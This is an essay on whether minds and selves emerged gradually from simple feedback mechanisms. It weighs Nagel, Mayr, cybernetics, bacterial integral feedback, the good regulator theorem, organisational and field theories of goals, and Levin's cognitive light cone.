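# Intelligence as a late elaboration of simple goal-directed mechanisms: arguments for and against treating the self as emerging gradually

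## What the dispute is about

Gradualism about the mind is the view that minds and selves arose through a continuous series of intermediate forms, with no definite first mind or self. A common version starts the series with feedback mechanisms like those that keep a cell's chemistry stable, and treats intelligence as a late elaboration of them. Some critics reply that such mechanisms have no goals of their own, so evolution had no simple goals to build on. Others accept that the mechanisms have simple goals but think that learning, reasoning or selfhood brought a difference in kind, not just more of the same capacity.

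A thermostat turns the heater on when a room cools below 20 °C, a bacterium swims towards food, and a thirty-year-old pays part of every salary into a pension. All three tend towards an end state, and in English we can say that each is "trying" to reach it. They may not share much else. Whoever turned the dial set the thermostat's target, and natural selection set the bacterium's. The saver chose her own target, could drop it tomorrow, and is acting for a future that is decades away and may never arrive. Gradualists tend to see the three as the same phenomenon in different degrees, while their critics suspect that "trying" is one word for things with little in common.

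### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

The thermostat certainly has a feedback loop, a mechanism that senses a state, compares it with a reference and acts to reduce the difference. A thermometer senses the temperature, the dial fixes the reference (the set point), and a switch controls the heater. The room then warms, the reading changes, and the cycle starts over. The human body has similar loops. When body temperature rises too far, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, widens the blood vessels near the skin and triggers sweating, both of which shed heat (Beni and Friston, *Carving teleology at its joints*, 2024). A bacterium also steers by comparing the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago.

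A feedback loop is a mechanism, whereas goal-directedness is a pattern in a system's behaviour. The philosopher Ernest Nagel identified two signs of this pattern, which Bedau sets out in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is persistent if the system can adjust, within limits, to disturbances that would keep it from the end state. It is plastic if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90%. After a long drink, the kidneys remove water faster. After heavy sweating, they remove it more slowly and the muscles release more water into the blood. Neither sign requires the system to have a representation of the end state, meaning an internal state that stands for it and can be wrong about it.

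A marble in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim and rolls back after a nudge, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the disturbing and correcting forces be independent except where the system's own organisation links them. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. If the governor is unhitched, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the link between the two comes from the machine and not from the laws of nature. Bedau answers that the marble meets this condition too, because if the bowl is shattered, the correcting force no longer balances the disturbance. Requiring a second correcting force does not help either, since a steel pendulum with a magnet under it has two and is no more goal-directed than a pendulum without the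 magnet. Bedau concludes that a purely descriptive test leaves out value.

These signs also fit human behaviour badly, because people often pursue a goal for a while, then get distracted, change their minds or give up. Okasha observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that not all human behaviour is persistent, and that we more likely call human action goal-directed because it comes from a conscious representation of the goal. If that is right, the saver and the thermostat may both count as goal-directed, but on separate grounds. Persistence and plasticity are still useful as evidence, because an experimenter can test for them in anything that moves or grows, but they don't settle what a goal is.

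### Two ways of sorting ends

Biologists of the early twentieth century had reason to distrust talk of goals in nature. Such talk recalled the divine craftsman of Plato's cosmology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* contrasts with Aristotle's view that the goal of an organism's development lies within the organism. It also seemed to imply that a future state could cause a present one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed keeping the idea of purpose without the backward causation. Their essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

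Rosenblueth and colleagues treat any object as a source of outputs in response to inputs, whatever it is made of, and divide its behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is active if it draws on the object's own store of energy, which excludes the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this test, but a clock does not, because its hands move towards no final state, even though its maker had a purpose. Purposeful behaviour is called "teleological" only when the remaining error, the gap between the present state and the goal, controls what the object does. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological, because it is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. The present error causes each correction, so no future state has to act on the present, and a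 teleological system can be as deterministic as any other.

The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower must also foresee the path of the stone, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. On this scheme the thermostat and the bacterium are close together, and the saver is higher on the same scale. There may be a gap in the scale, though. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction while humans can reach quite high ones, and that this may be one feature of the "discontinuity" between human behaviour and that of other high mammals. Higher orders of prediction sound like a difference of degree, and the essay does not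 reconcile this with a discontinuity.

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that goal-directed processes are characterised by what starts them, rather than by feedback. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) first set aside processes that reach an end through natural law alone, such as a hot iron cooling to room temperature or a stone falling to the ground. He called these teleomatic and held that they have an endpoint but no goal. Migration, courtship and the growth of an embryo are teleonomic, which means that a programme directs them. By a programme, Mayr meant coded information that exists before the process starts and specifies both the end and the steps towards it. Some programmes are closed, with complete instructions in the DNA. Others are open to experience, as when a gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent but learns after hatching whom to follow. In Mayr's view,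 negative feedback helps a teleonomic process reach its end accurately but does not start it.

Ferreira (2026) draws the same boundary in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theory of software assistants. Feedback explains how a system steers towards a target once that target is active, but not which of several possible targets should become active. Comparing this month's balance with the plan is the easy part of the pension saver's problem; she also had to decide that old age mattered more than a holiday.

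Mayr was late to add deliberate ends to his list. In 1992 he left out human intentions because he thought they brought psychology into the analysis. In *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in 1997, he admitted that he had long ignored the category "because it bothered me". He reversed the exclusion in *What Makes Biology Unique?* (2004), citing jays that bury seeds in autumn and find them at the end of winter, and lionesses that split into two groups so that one can cut off the prey's escape. He saw no difference in principle between such planning and human planning, but distinguished both from merely programmed behaviour.

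So Mayr's scheme puts the three cases that began the dispute into different categories. The saver acts deliberately, and the bacterium runs a programme. The thermostat is only an analogue of a goal-directed system, since by 1992 Mayr no longer counted human artefacts as genuinely goal-directed.

The weak point is the programme. Okasha calls it at best a metaphor, because gene expression often depends on outside triggers, which makes the genome a poor candidate for a fixed set of instructions that starts everything off. Okasha prefers to look for an inner representation of the end state that helps to produce the behaviour, but concedes that nobody has shown that this account covers embryos and kidneys. Other authors want to widen the notion of goal-directedness rather than repair it. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) apply it to purely physical systems as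 well as living ones, which removes the boundary Mayr drew between life and the rest of nature.

Some of this disagreement is verbal. Okasha points out that students of animal behaviour use "goal-directed" in a narrower sense than Nagel or Mayr did, for behaviour that stems from something like beliefs and desires. An insect flying towards a lamp is goal-directed in Nagel's sense, but in the narrower sense it is a textbook example of behaviour that is not. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson tests for the narrower sense by training a rat to press a lever for a reward, then using conditioning to make the reward unappealing. If the rat keeps pressing, its action is a habit. Flexible behaviour does not guarantee the narrower sort of goal either. *Portia* spiders seem to plan the long detours they make to reach prey they can no longer see, but in experiments that Okasha cites, researchers traced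 the detours to a simple rule about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view.

### Four claims that travel together

A statement such as "intelligence evolved from simple goal-seeking" can mean at least four things, and a reader who accepts one of them may accept the others without noticing.

1. Descent: minds descend from simpler systems.
2. Shared mechanism: the mechanisms that ran those simpler systems still operate in minds.
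3. Sameness in kind: complex goal-directedness is the same in kind as simple goal-directedness.
4. No sharp beginning: no first self ever appeared, because selves shade off into things that are not selves.

Ordinary evolutionary biology accounts for descent, and physiology has found a good deal of shared mechanism. For example, a machine that chases a moving light and corrects too strongly will overshoot, correct harder in the other direction, and swing wider each time until it misses. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, does much the same when lifting a glass of water. The hand is steady at rest, but it swings more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues inferred from this similarity that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. If so, even a deliberate act like taking a drink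 depends on a feedback loop of the same general type as the torpedo's.

It does not follow that deciding to drink is a loop of that type. The woman with the pension sweats when she is hot, by a mechanism far older than pensions, but one can accept this and still hold that her saving and her sweating are different sorts of thing. Beni and Friston defend roughly this view. They describe all self-organising systems with a single principle, that a system behaves so as to keep its free energy low. Free energy is roughly an upper limit on how surprising the system's sensory input is, given its model of what causes that input. Some systems do this only for the present moment. Others have models that extend far enough in time to work out what would happen if they acted one way or another, and choose accordingly. Beni and Friston ascribe human-like agency only to systems that plan in this way, writing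 that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

They contrast this with the biologist Michael Levin, who sees goal-directedness at many nested levels, from cells upwards, and who, on their reading, blurs the line between true agents and everything else. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a review of the research field called diverse intelligence, emphasises the "continuity of human goal-directedness with our unicellular origins". "Continuity" here could mean shared descent, which is hardly disputed, or sameness in kind, which is a much stronger thesis and needs its own argument.

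A person can also accept descent and shared mechanism but reject the claim that the self has no sharp beginning. Someone who thinks that a creature either feels something or feels nothing, with no halfway state, can accept all of evolutionary biology, including that human neurons regulate their salts much as single cells do, and still conclude that some animal was the first to feel. Small changes in anatomy need not produce small changes in everything that depends on anatomy, just as a species that dwindles one animal at a time still becomes extinct on a particular day.

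The self could lack a sharp beginning and still differ in kind from the simple mechanisms that came before it. Okasha points out that the distinction between real intentions and behaviour that only looks intentional can have borderline cases and still have clear cases on either side. Gradualists who show that nobody can identify the first self have therefore not yet shown that a self differs from a thermostat only in complexity. Critics can make the opposite mistake if they infer from the obvious difference between a bacterium and a person that the change must have happened in a single step.

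How plausible a sharp beginning looks depends a good deal on the meaning of "self", and three senses are in use.

- A bounded goal-pursuer: a unit with an inside and an outside that works towards ends of its own.
- A system that models itself: one that represents itself as distinct from its surroundings.
- A subject of experience: something that feels, and for which things can go well or badly from its own point of view.

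The saver is a self in all three senses. A bacterium has a membrane and a direction of travel, so it is a fair candidate for a self in the first sense, but its swimming is no reason to think it represents itself. Self-modelling plausibly develops in parts, since an animal could keep track of where its limbs are without keeping track of what it knows. Intermediate cases are hardest to imagine for experience, so the idea of a first self is most appealing there.

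## Whether simple mechanisms have goals of their own

The thermostat is the usual example of a simple mechanism with a goal, yet a heating loop need not reach the temperature on its dial. Suppose that a room loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside, and that a heater works harder the further the room is below the set point. (Most household heaters only switch on and off, but a graded one is easier to analyse.) The room's temperature T then changes at the rate

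dT/dt = −a(T − T₀) + k(S − T)

where T₀ is the temperature outside, S is the set point, a is the leakiness of the room and k is the strength of the heater's response to a given error. Let time run in hours, with a = 0.1, k = 0.4, 5 °C outside and a set point of 20 °C.

The room settles at T = (aT₀ + kS)/(a + k) = (0.5 + 8)/0.5 = 17 °C. At that temperature it loses 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 degrees an hour and the heater supplies 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. At 20 °C the error would be zero, the heater would be off, and the room would cool again. Engineers call this proportional control, and the heater keeps running only while some error remains. A stronger heater reduces the error but does not remove it. With k = 4, the room settles at about 19.6 °C.

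So it is risky to infer a goal from behaviour alone. The room approaches 17 °C from any starting temperature and returns there after someone briefly opens a window, so by Nagel's two signs its end state is 17, although the dial is at 20. The equation simplifies to dT/dt = −0.5(T − 17), which also describes an unheated, leakier room when it is 17 °C outside. Mayr would have classed that room with the cooling iron, as having an endpoint but no goal. The two rooms behave differently only when the weather changes. If it gets ten degrees colder outside, the unheated room ends up ten degrees colder and the heated room only two degrees colder.

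The controller can eliminate the three-degree shortfall by accumulating past error in a store, z, which grows at the rate S − T, and adding mz to the heating. The store keeps growing while the room is below 20 °C and can stop changing only when T equals S. With m = 0.05, a room that starts at 17 °C warms to 20 °C and stays there. The store then holds 30 degree-hours of past error, enough to supply the 1.5 degrees an hour that the room loses at 20 °C. If the temperature outside falls to −5 °C, the room cools at first, the store rises to 50 degree-hours, and the room returns to 20 °C. Engineers have used this method, called integral feedback, for nearly a century (Andrews, Kochen and colleagues, 2025, *Signal integration and integral feedback control with biochemical reaction networks*).

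### The same device in a bacterium

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It cannot turn towards food, but it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so runs in a good direction last longer.

Active receptors on the cell's surface set off a chain of signals that makes the cell tumble, and food molecules that bind to the receptors make them less active. An enzyme called CheR then attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the inactive receptors, which makes them more active again. A second enzyme, CheB, removes tags from active receptors. Within minutes the activity returns to its baseline even though the food is still there, and the cell can respond to the next change. The tags, which correspond to the heater's store, add up the difference between the cell's tendency to tumble and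 its set point. Because they lag behind events, they also serve as a short memory of recent conditions.

Earlier experiments had shown that the return to baseline stays precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change dramatically. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) explained this by showing that integral feedback is built into the structure of a leading mathematical model of the pathway, and argued that some form of it is necessary for precision this robust. Xiao and Doyle showed more generally, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, that across a large class of systems, robust and exact return to a baseline occurs if and only if there is integral feedback.

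A cell can have a set point without having a dial. Andrews and colleagues describe a simple chemical scheme that produces one. Substance P forms at a rate proportional to the concentration of a protein E, and an enzyme already working at full capacity breaks P down at a constant rate, so dP/dt = fE − d. P stops changing only when E = d/f. Since P also suppresses the production of E, any excess of E leads to more P and hence to less E, until E is back at d/f. This set point is the ratio of two reaction rates. No part of the cell represents it, and nobody chose it. Because P cannot fall below zero, it can hold E down but cannot push it up.

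In this way, *E. coli* regulates the activity of its own receptors. If the bacterium has the goal of reaching food, that goal is not the set point of its feedback loop. It moves towards food only because receptor activity takes time to return to the set point. If it returned instantly, the receptors would never leave their set point and the cell would wander at random.

The loop even breaks down in a way that may be useful. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured how completely the pathway recovered after a sudden dose of attractant. The recovery was less complete at higher doses, probably because the four or five sites for methyl groups on each receptor start to fill up. In simulations of 4,000 cells, a drop in precision to around 60% hardly slowed the climb up a gradient, though it spread the cells out around the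 peak. For the amino acids serine and cysteine, precision collapsed in roughly the range of concentrations where they begin to slow the bacterium's growth. Neumann and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have favoured the imprecision because it stops cells from gathering where their food becomes harmful. If they are right, an engineer who knew only the loop would mistake something that benefits the bacterium for a fault, and would have to look beyond the loop to discover the error.

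### Whether every regulator contains a model

Some theorists argue that regulators have more than a set point, because nothing can control a system well without a model of it. They usually cite *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). In that paper, the state of the regulator and the state of the rest of the system together determine an outcome. For example, when a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the regulator is the hunter's brain and the system is the bird and the gun. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure the variation by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

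Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has a single response h(s) for each state s of the system. To prove it, suppose an optimal regulator responds to the same state in different ways that lead to different outcomes. Moving a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one makes the distribution more uneven, which lowers the entropy. This is a contradiction, because an optimal regulator already keeps the entropy as low as possible. All the regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of those responses.

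This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. A regulator that chooses at random between two equally effective responses does just as well but is not a model in this sense. Conant and Ashby accept this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex. More importantly, a "model" here is only a rule that assigns an action to each state. The proportional heater's output, k(S − T), follows such a rule, but the heater predicts nothing. A controller that reliably froze the pipes would also get a perfect score, because the theorem scores regulators only by low entropy. It therefore cannot be used to determine what a regulator is for. Conant and Ashby infer that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, but that requires a richer notion of model than the one in their proof.

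Conant and Ashby are more convincing when they distinguish regulation by error from regulation by cause. A loop that responds to error can't act until the error has happened. Cows have such a loop for blood temperature, but when icy air hits a cow's skin, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the nervous system responds to the cause of the coming error. A thermometer outside the house could do the same for the heater by adding a(S − T₀) to the heater's output, but the installer would need to know exactly how leaky the room was. Integral feedback works without that knowledge but allows a temporary error. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive" and hold that higher organisms evolved progressively towards regulation by cause. That would give gradualists a series of regulators in which anticipation grows by steps.

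Artificial life researchers have built many simple, lifelike agents that do their jobs with no apparent model of their environment. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reconcile these cases with the old slogan that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates by changing what "model" means. An observer first picks a "good set", the joint states of agent and environment that count as success, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. For each internal state of the agent, the observer can then list the environmental states that occur with it in that collection and treat them as what the agent "believes" is possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent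 is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs update consistently with what it does and senses, and always imply that its goal is being met.

In the heater with a store, for example, the store settles at 30 when it is 5 °C outside and at 50 when it is −5 °C. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but an observer who reads the store can work out the weather, and may say that the controller believes it is cold out. If someone leaves a window open on a 5 °C day and heat escapes fast enough to raise the store to 50, the observer can say that the controller is wrong about the weather, or that it is right about the heat loss and never had a view about the weather. Nothing in the controller determines which description is correct.

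By Virgo and colleagues' definition, even a doorstop has a "belief". It has only one internal state, so its belief never changes, and they call this model trivial. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has a model that changes with every clue, and many living and artificial systems fall somewhere between. They also say that the good set comes from the observer. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but two observers can attribute different goals to the same machine. The theorem therefore cannot show that a mechanism has a goal of its own, because an observer must supply the goal before the theorem applies.

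### Goals from an enclosing field

Two groups of theorists have tried to ground goals in nature rather than in an observer's interpretation, one by looking outside the system and the other by looking inside it. Babcock and McShea (2023) take the first approach in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*. According to their field theory, a thing behaves persistently and plastically because a larger structure surrounds it and directs it wherever it goes. A sea turtle can return from almost anywhere to the beach where it hatched because the earth's magnetic field is almost everywhere. The "field" can also be a chemical gradient or the sloping bank of a lake. Unlike Bedau, they accept that the marble in the bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally because it is so simple.

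Babcock and McShea's favourite case is the dung beetle. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung has to get away from the pile before a rival steals the ball, and it heads off in a straight line, over stones and through bushes. It steers by light from the sky, including the Milky Way at night. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles lost their way. Babcock and McShea conclude that the beetle's nervous system is necessary but does not guide it. A route stored in the brain would be useless after the first knock off course, but the beetle could still steer by the sky.

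Agency is separate from goal-directedness. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea define agency as direction from inside a system, which increases with the number and depth of the system's nested levels. They compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea with one who swims out to escape some noisy children. Both move persistently away from the shore, but a want directs the second swimmer's limbs. Babcock and McShea treat this want as a large pattern of neural activity surrounding the smaller centres that control movement. A rock falling down a well has almost no agency, a bacterium has some because it controls its own flagella, and a beetle has more.

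The theory has some odd consequences, which Babcock and McShea accept. A bacterium in a food gradient gives up some control to the gradient, so it has less agency than one wandering aimlessly in plain water, even though the second one starves. A beetle gains agency when its eyes are covered and it loses its way. A hurricane has a little agency too, because its rotation directs its own eye. They reply that maximum agency is not good for an organism, which does best when its surroundings partly direct it.

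A more serious difficulty is that the field often does not contain the goal. A beetle could use the Milky Way to steer towards the dung pile as easily as away from it, so something other than the sky must set its destination. Similarly, a gradient of serine has a direction, but the bacterium swims in that direction only because of its receptors and their wiring. Babcock and McShea concede that we cannot tell from facts about the field alone whether a thing in it will be goal-directed. They could add that the beetle's wish to leave is itself an internal field that directs smaller parts of the beetle. That may be right, but then the beetle's internal organisation explains what its surroundings were supposed to explain.

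### Goals from self-maintenance

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's organisational account begins with the parts of a cell that channel chemical reactions and outlast them, such as enzymes and the membrane. They call these parts constraints. All constraints eventually wear out, but the cell survives because they rebuild one another. Enzymes help to make the membrane, for example, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. This mutual dependence is called "closure of constraints". In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) link this closure to goals. They argue that a cell's activity helps to determine whether the conditions for its existence continue to hold. In that sense the cell determines itself, and its goal is to maintain those conditions. A merely circular process does not have a goal in this sense, because the system has to produce its own constraints.

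On this account, the bacterium has a goal and the thermostat does not, because the bacterium uses the food it reaches to build new receptors and flagella, whereas the warmth of a room does nothing to make or repair the thermostat. The account also implies that a bacterium can fail, unlike a falling rock. A bacterium that swims into poison has gone wrong by a standard that comes from its own organisation.

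This standard can be difficult to apply. *E. coli* also responds to MeAsp, a laboratory compound that is chemically similar to the amino acid aspartate but that the cell cannot digest. Swimming up a gradient of MeAsp does nothing to maintain the bacterium. Defenders of the organisational account can call this an error because such swimming normally leads to food, but that defence relies on what happens on other occasions and in other bacteria, not on how this cell is organised now. The case is easier to explain with theories that define a trait's purpose by its evolutionary history.

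Other critics doubt that self-production is enough to give a system a goal. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, objects to the older theory of autopoiesis (self-production), from which the organisational account developed, because autocatalysis also has the defining features of autopoiesis but has no goal. In autocatalysis, the products of a reaction speed up that same reaction. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, accepts that closure of constraints shows where agency is located in the physical world but asks what is left for goals to explain, since they look redundant if the constraints already account for everything the cell does.

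Fulda compares this with Denis Walsh's ecological account, which starts from behaviour. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would turn left if the gazelle jumped left and run straight if the gazelle ran straight. In each case, it does what catching the gazelle requires. An amoeba that hunts smaller cells shows the same pattern with entirely different machinery, so explaining the behaviour by its goal captures something that describing either mechanism would miss. However, the ecological account does not explain which physical systems can have goals or why. Fulda proposes first identifying agents by their behaviour, then using closure of constraints to explain how a physical system can behave that way.

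In a public conversation reported in the essay *Goals Go All the Way Down*, Levin argued that any system capable of error already has norms, and that even models of simple gene networks can learn. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon replied that better and worse make sense only if there is somebody or something for whom they are better or worse. For example, if a room is stuck at 17 °C, the heater is in error according to its dial, but only the person in the room is worse off. In a later comment on the essay, Levin emphasized the observer, who has to work hard to notice agency in its simplest forms. This is close to the view of Virgo and colleagues, and it leaves open Deacon's question of who benefits, since noticing a pattern in a system does not show that anything matters to it.

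The table compares the three approaches on five cases. The field theory entry for the thermostat and every entry in the last column are inferences from the theorists' principles, and the theorists themselves may have classified these cases differently.

| Case | Feedback loop? | Field theory | Organisational account | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock falling in a well | No | Minimal goal, almost no agency | No goal | Nobody |
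| Marble in a bowl | No | Minimal goal, almost no agency | No goal | Nobody |
| Thermostat | Yes | Goal, very little agency | No goal of its own | The householder |
| Bacterium | Yes | Goal, some agency | Goal of its own | The bacterium |
| Dung beetle | Yes | Goal, more agency | Goal of its own | The beetle |

### Assigned goals and intrinsic goals

The approaches disagree most about the thermostat. The argument against giving it a goal of its own is that a person chose its target of 20 °C and could have chosen 15, and the thermostat would last equally long at either temperature. The target is therefore the person's goal. Fulda calls the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derivative, because their designers fix them, and those of organisms intrinsic. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, raise a related objection to broad definitions of agency. A flame, a hurricane,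 a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but if that makes them all agents, the word no longer distinguishes norms that a system generates from norms that a designer, an observer or an external field supplies.

One reply is that the bacterium did not choose its set point either. Natural selection fixed its reaction rates, just as a householder fixed the thermostat's dial, so if an outside source makes a goal derivative, the bacterium's goals are derivative too. The critic can answer that selection has no purposes, so the bacterium's goal belongs to nobody else. But the original complaint was that the thermostat's target came from outside, not that some other agent wanted it. And if a goal belonged to the bacterium just because nobody else owned it, the rock at the bottom of the well would own its goal as well. To exclude the rock, the critic has to rely on the idea that the bacterium has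 something at stake.

Engineered cells separate these considerations. Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built a synthetic integral controller into living cells. In one family of such controllers, Andrews and colleagues explain, two kinds of molecule bind to each other one for one and cancel out. The surplus of either kind is therefore a running total of the difference between their production rates, and it does the same job as the heater's store. Andrews and colleagues also describe a feedback system that another team put into mammalian cells, using altered versions of signalling proteins from *E. coli*. Evolution produced the original proteins, people chose what the feedback system should do, and a living cell makes it.

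Suppose such a loop holds steady the amount of a protein that breaks down an antibiotic. In a dish without the antibiotic, the loop uses energy and does nothing for the cell, and its target seems to be the engineer's. If the antibiotic is added, the cell dies unless the loop works. On the organisational account, the loop now serves the cell's own goal, although its mechanism, set point and history haven't changed. Anyone who ties ownership to origin must say that the target is still the engineer's, even though the cell's life depends on it. I suspect most people would side with the organisational account here, which favours judging whose goal it is by the loop's present role rather than its origin.

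A machine can have something at stake too, without being alive. One example would be a battery-powered thermostat whose circuits fail permanently if the room freezes. It lasts longer if it reaches its target, but it cannot make or repair any of its parts, so it meets only one part of the organisational condition. Viruses are a natural example. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a virus on its own does not rebuild the constraints it needs to persist, though inside a host it takes part in processes that do. They allow for weaker precursors of agency before closure is complete, and hold that a synthetic, non-living system could qualify as an agent if it regenerated itself and generated its own norms in a comparable way.

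The thermostat matters less to the gradualist's case than the debate suggests, because intelligent organisms descend from bacteria-like cells, and both field theory and the organisational account attribute goals to bacteria. A critic can therefore be right that the heater's goal is borrowed without showing anything about whether evolution had simple goals to build on. It is harder for the gradualist to explain how the first goals arose. Deacon found even bacteria too complex for explaining how purpose began, so he worked with an idealised system of self-maintaining physical processes. If the mutual rebuilding of constraints developed piece by piece, then goals of a system's own may have had no definite beginning. If it works only when all the parts are in place, there was a first system with goals of its own, and it was much simpler than a cell.

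## The argument that minds grew from simple goal-seeking by degrees

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Michael Levin (2019) asks how evolution got from the first chemical systems with feedback to people, leaving aside how those systems arose. He argues that large goals grew out of small ones. The smallest unit, which he calls the "atom" of cognition, is homeostasis, in which a living thing keeps some quantity, such as the concentration of a chemical, within the range it needs to survive.

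No single part of a homeostatic feedback loop achieves the goal alone, so Levin attributes the goal to the whole system. He also treats the pursuit of goals as the core of being a self, which makes a single cell a small self in the sense of a bounded goal-pursuer. This claim concerns what cells can do and leaves open whether they feel anything. Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a 2020 article that single cells are agents with their own agendas. The commentary *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes that the two explicitly said they were not calling cells conscious.

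### From set points to distant goals

A very simple organism can have preferences only about its immediate, present surroundings. In Levin's sequence, evolution then adds chemical steps between the cell's sensors and its response. These steps delay the response, and feedback among them can preserve a trace of a stimulus after it has gone. Levin's example is a bacterium climbing a food gradient, and he says its short memory lets it anticipate. That description is generous, because nothing in the cell represents the food ahead. The memory is useful because gradients tend to continue.

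The earliest memories may have stored the remembered thing itself. A slime mould can learn to cross a bridge of salt to reach a reward, and it records the experience by storing salt in its body. In more complex organisms, the record is a setting of some internal mechanism, several chemical steps removed from the thing it records. Levin suggests that symbols may have begun this way. Such organisms can also learn by association. An animal can learn to seek or avoid something harmless in itself, such as a sound, because it has preceded food or injury.

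Cells that join into tissues extend this reach, because signals from neighbouring cells carry information about distant events to a cell in the middle. People who worry about the eventual death of the sun, and work on space travel because of it, are at the far end of the sequence.

Living organisms illustrate most of these steps, so those steps are at least possible. They are weaker evidence that the steps occurred in this order, because today's bacteria and slime moulds have been evolving for as long as we have. Levin offers the sequence as a hypothesis.

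Levin compares his account with Dennett's "stack of homunculi". A little man in the head (a homunculus) who watches a screen can't explain vision, because he needs eyes too. Dennett's solution was to replace him with a team of less intelligent homunculi, and each of those with a still duller team, until the ones at the bottom are so simple that a machine could do their work. Levin puts a homeostatic loop at the bottom and treats each higher level as "that same homunculus" with slightly more reach in space and time. Even the bottom level of Levin's stack therefore has a goal, whereas Dennett explains intelligence by parts that eventually have none.

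### The cognitive light cone

In physics, an event's light cone contains everything the event could affect or could have been affected by, given that no signal travels faster than light. Levin's cognitive light cone shows how far the largest goals a system can pursue extend in space and time. He draws it with time on one axis and all three dimensions of space compressed into the other.

A tick has a small cone because it has little memory or foresight and acts only on what is nearby. A dog remembers much more, can predict a little and cares about a larger area, but Levin thinks it probably cannot conceive of what will happen next month or in the next town. A human can work for causes that span the planet and outlast her own life. The cone measures the size of a system's goals, not how far it can sense, so a telescope's cone does not include the distant galaxies it detects. Cones can also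 shrink within a lifetime, as Levin thinks happens in cancer.

It isn't always clear what belongs inside the cone. In 2019, Levin defined its edge as the most distant events a system can measure and tries to regulate. In 2022, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* described the cone as the size of the goals a system can represent and work towards. *E. coli* regulates its receptors, so it has a small cone by the earlier definition. But no part of the cell represents the set point, so it may have no cone by the later one.

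The size of a sea turtle's cone as it crosses an ocean to its home beach depends on how we describe its goal. If its goal is to reach the beach, its cone is much larger than the dog's. If its goal at each moment is only to follow the local magnetic field, its cone is closer to the tick's. We therefore have to decide what the turtle's goal is before we can draw its cone, and deciding that was the original difficulty. Levin accepts that the scheme needs much more work before researchers can use it to study animal behaviour.

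The diagram is also limited as evidence that minds differ only in degree. Distance and duration are continuous quantities, so any two creatures appear on it as larger and smaller versions of the same thing. A temperature chart would likewise show ice and steam as differing only in degree, although they are different states of water. The pension saver's cone extends some decades into the future, but her critics' point was that she chose her goal and could drop it, and neither fact can be measured in space or time. Levin is right that further dimensions can easily be added, but a dimension for choosing one's own goals might turn out to have a gap in it. He himself expects to find "inflationary leaps" in evolution, in which a new kind of body greatly enlarged the cone.

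### Persuadability

Levin adapts Dennett's intentional stance to find out how much cognition a system has. Taking this stance means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing a chess program does this when she expects it to defend its queen. She could in principle predict the same move from the program's code or the physics of the chip, but that would take longer than the game allows. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires is little more than being reliably predictable in this way when the predictions would otherwise be very hard to get.

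Levin extends the test from predicting a system to changing it. A system's "persuadability" is the kind of intervention that changes its behaviour most efficiently, giving an experimenter the most prediction and control for the effort and knowledge she puts in. Levin's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* gives four landmarks. An experimenter has to rewire a mechanical clock, but she can reset a thermostat's target, train a dog, or give a person reasons.

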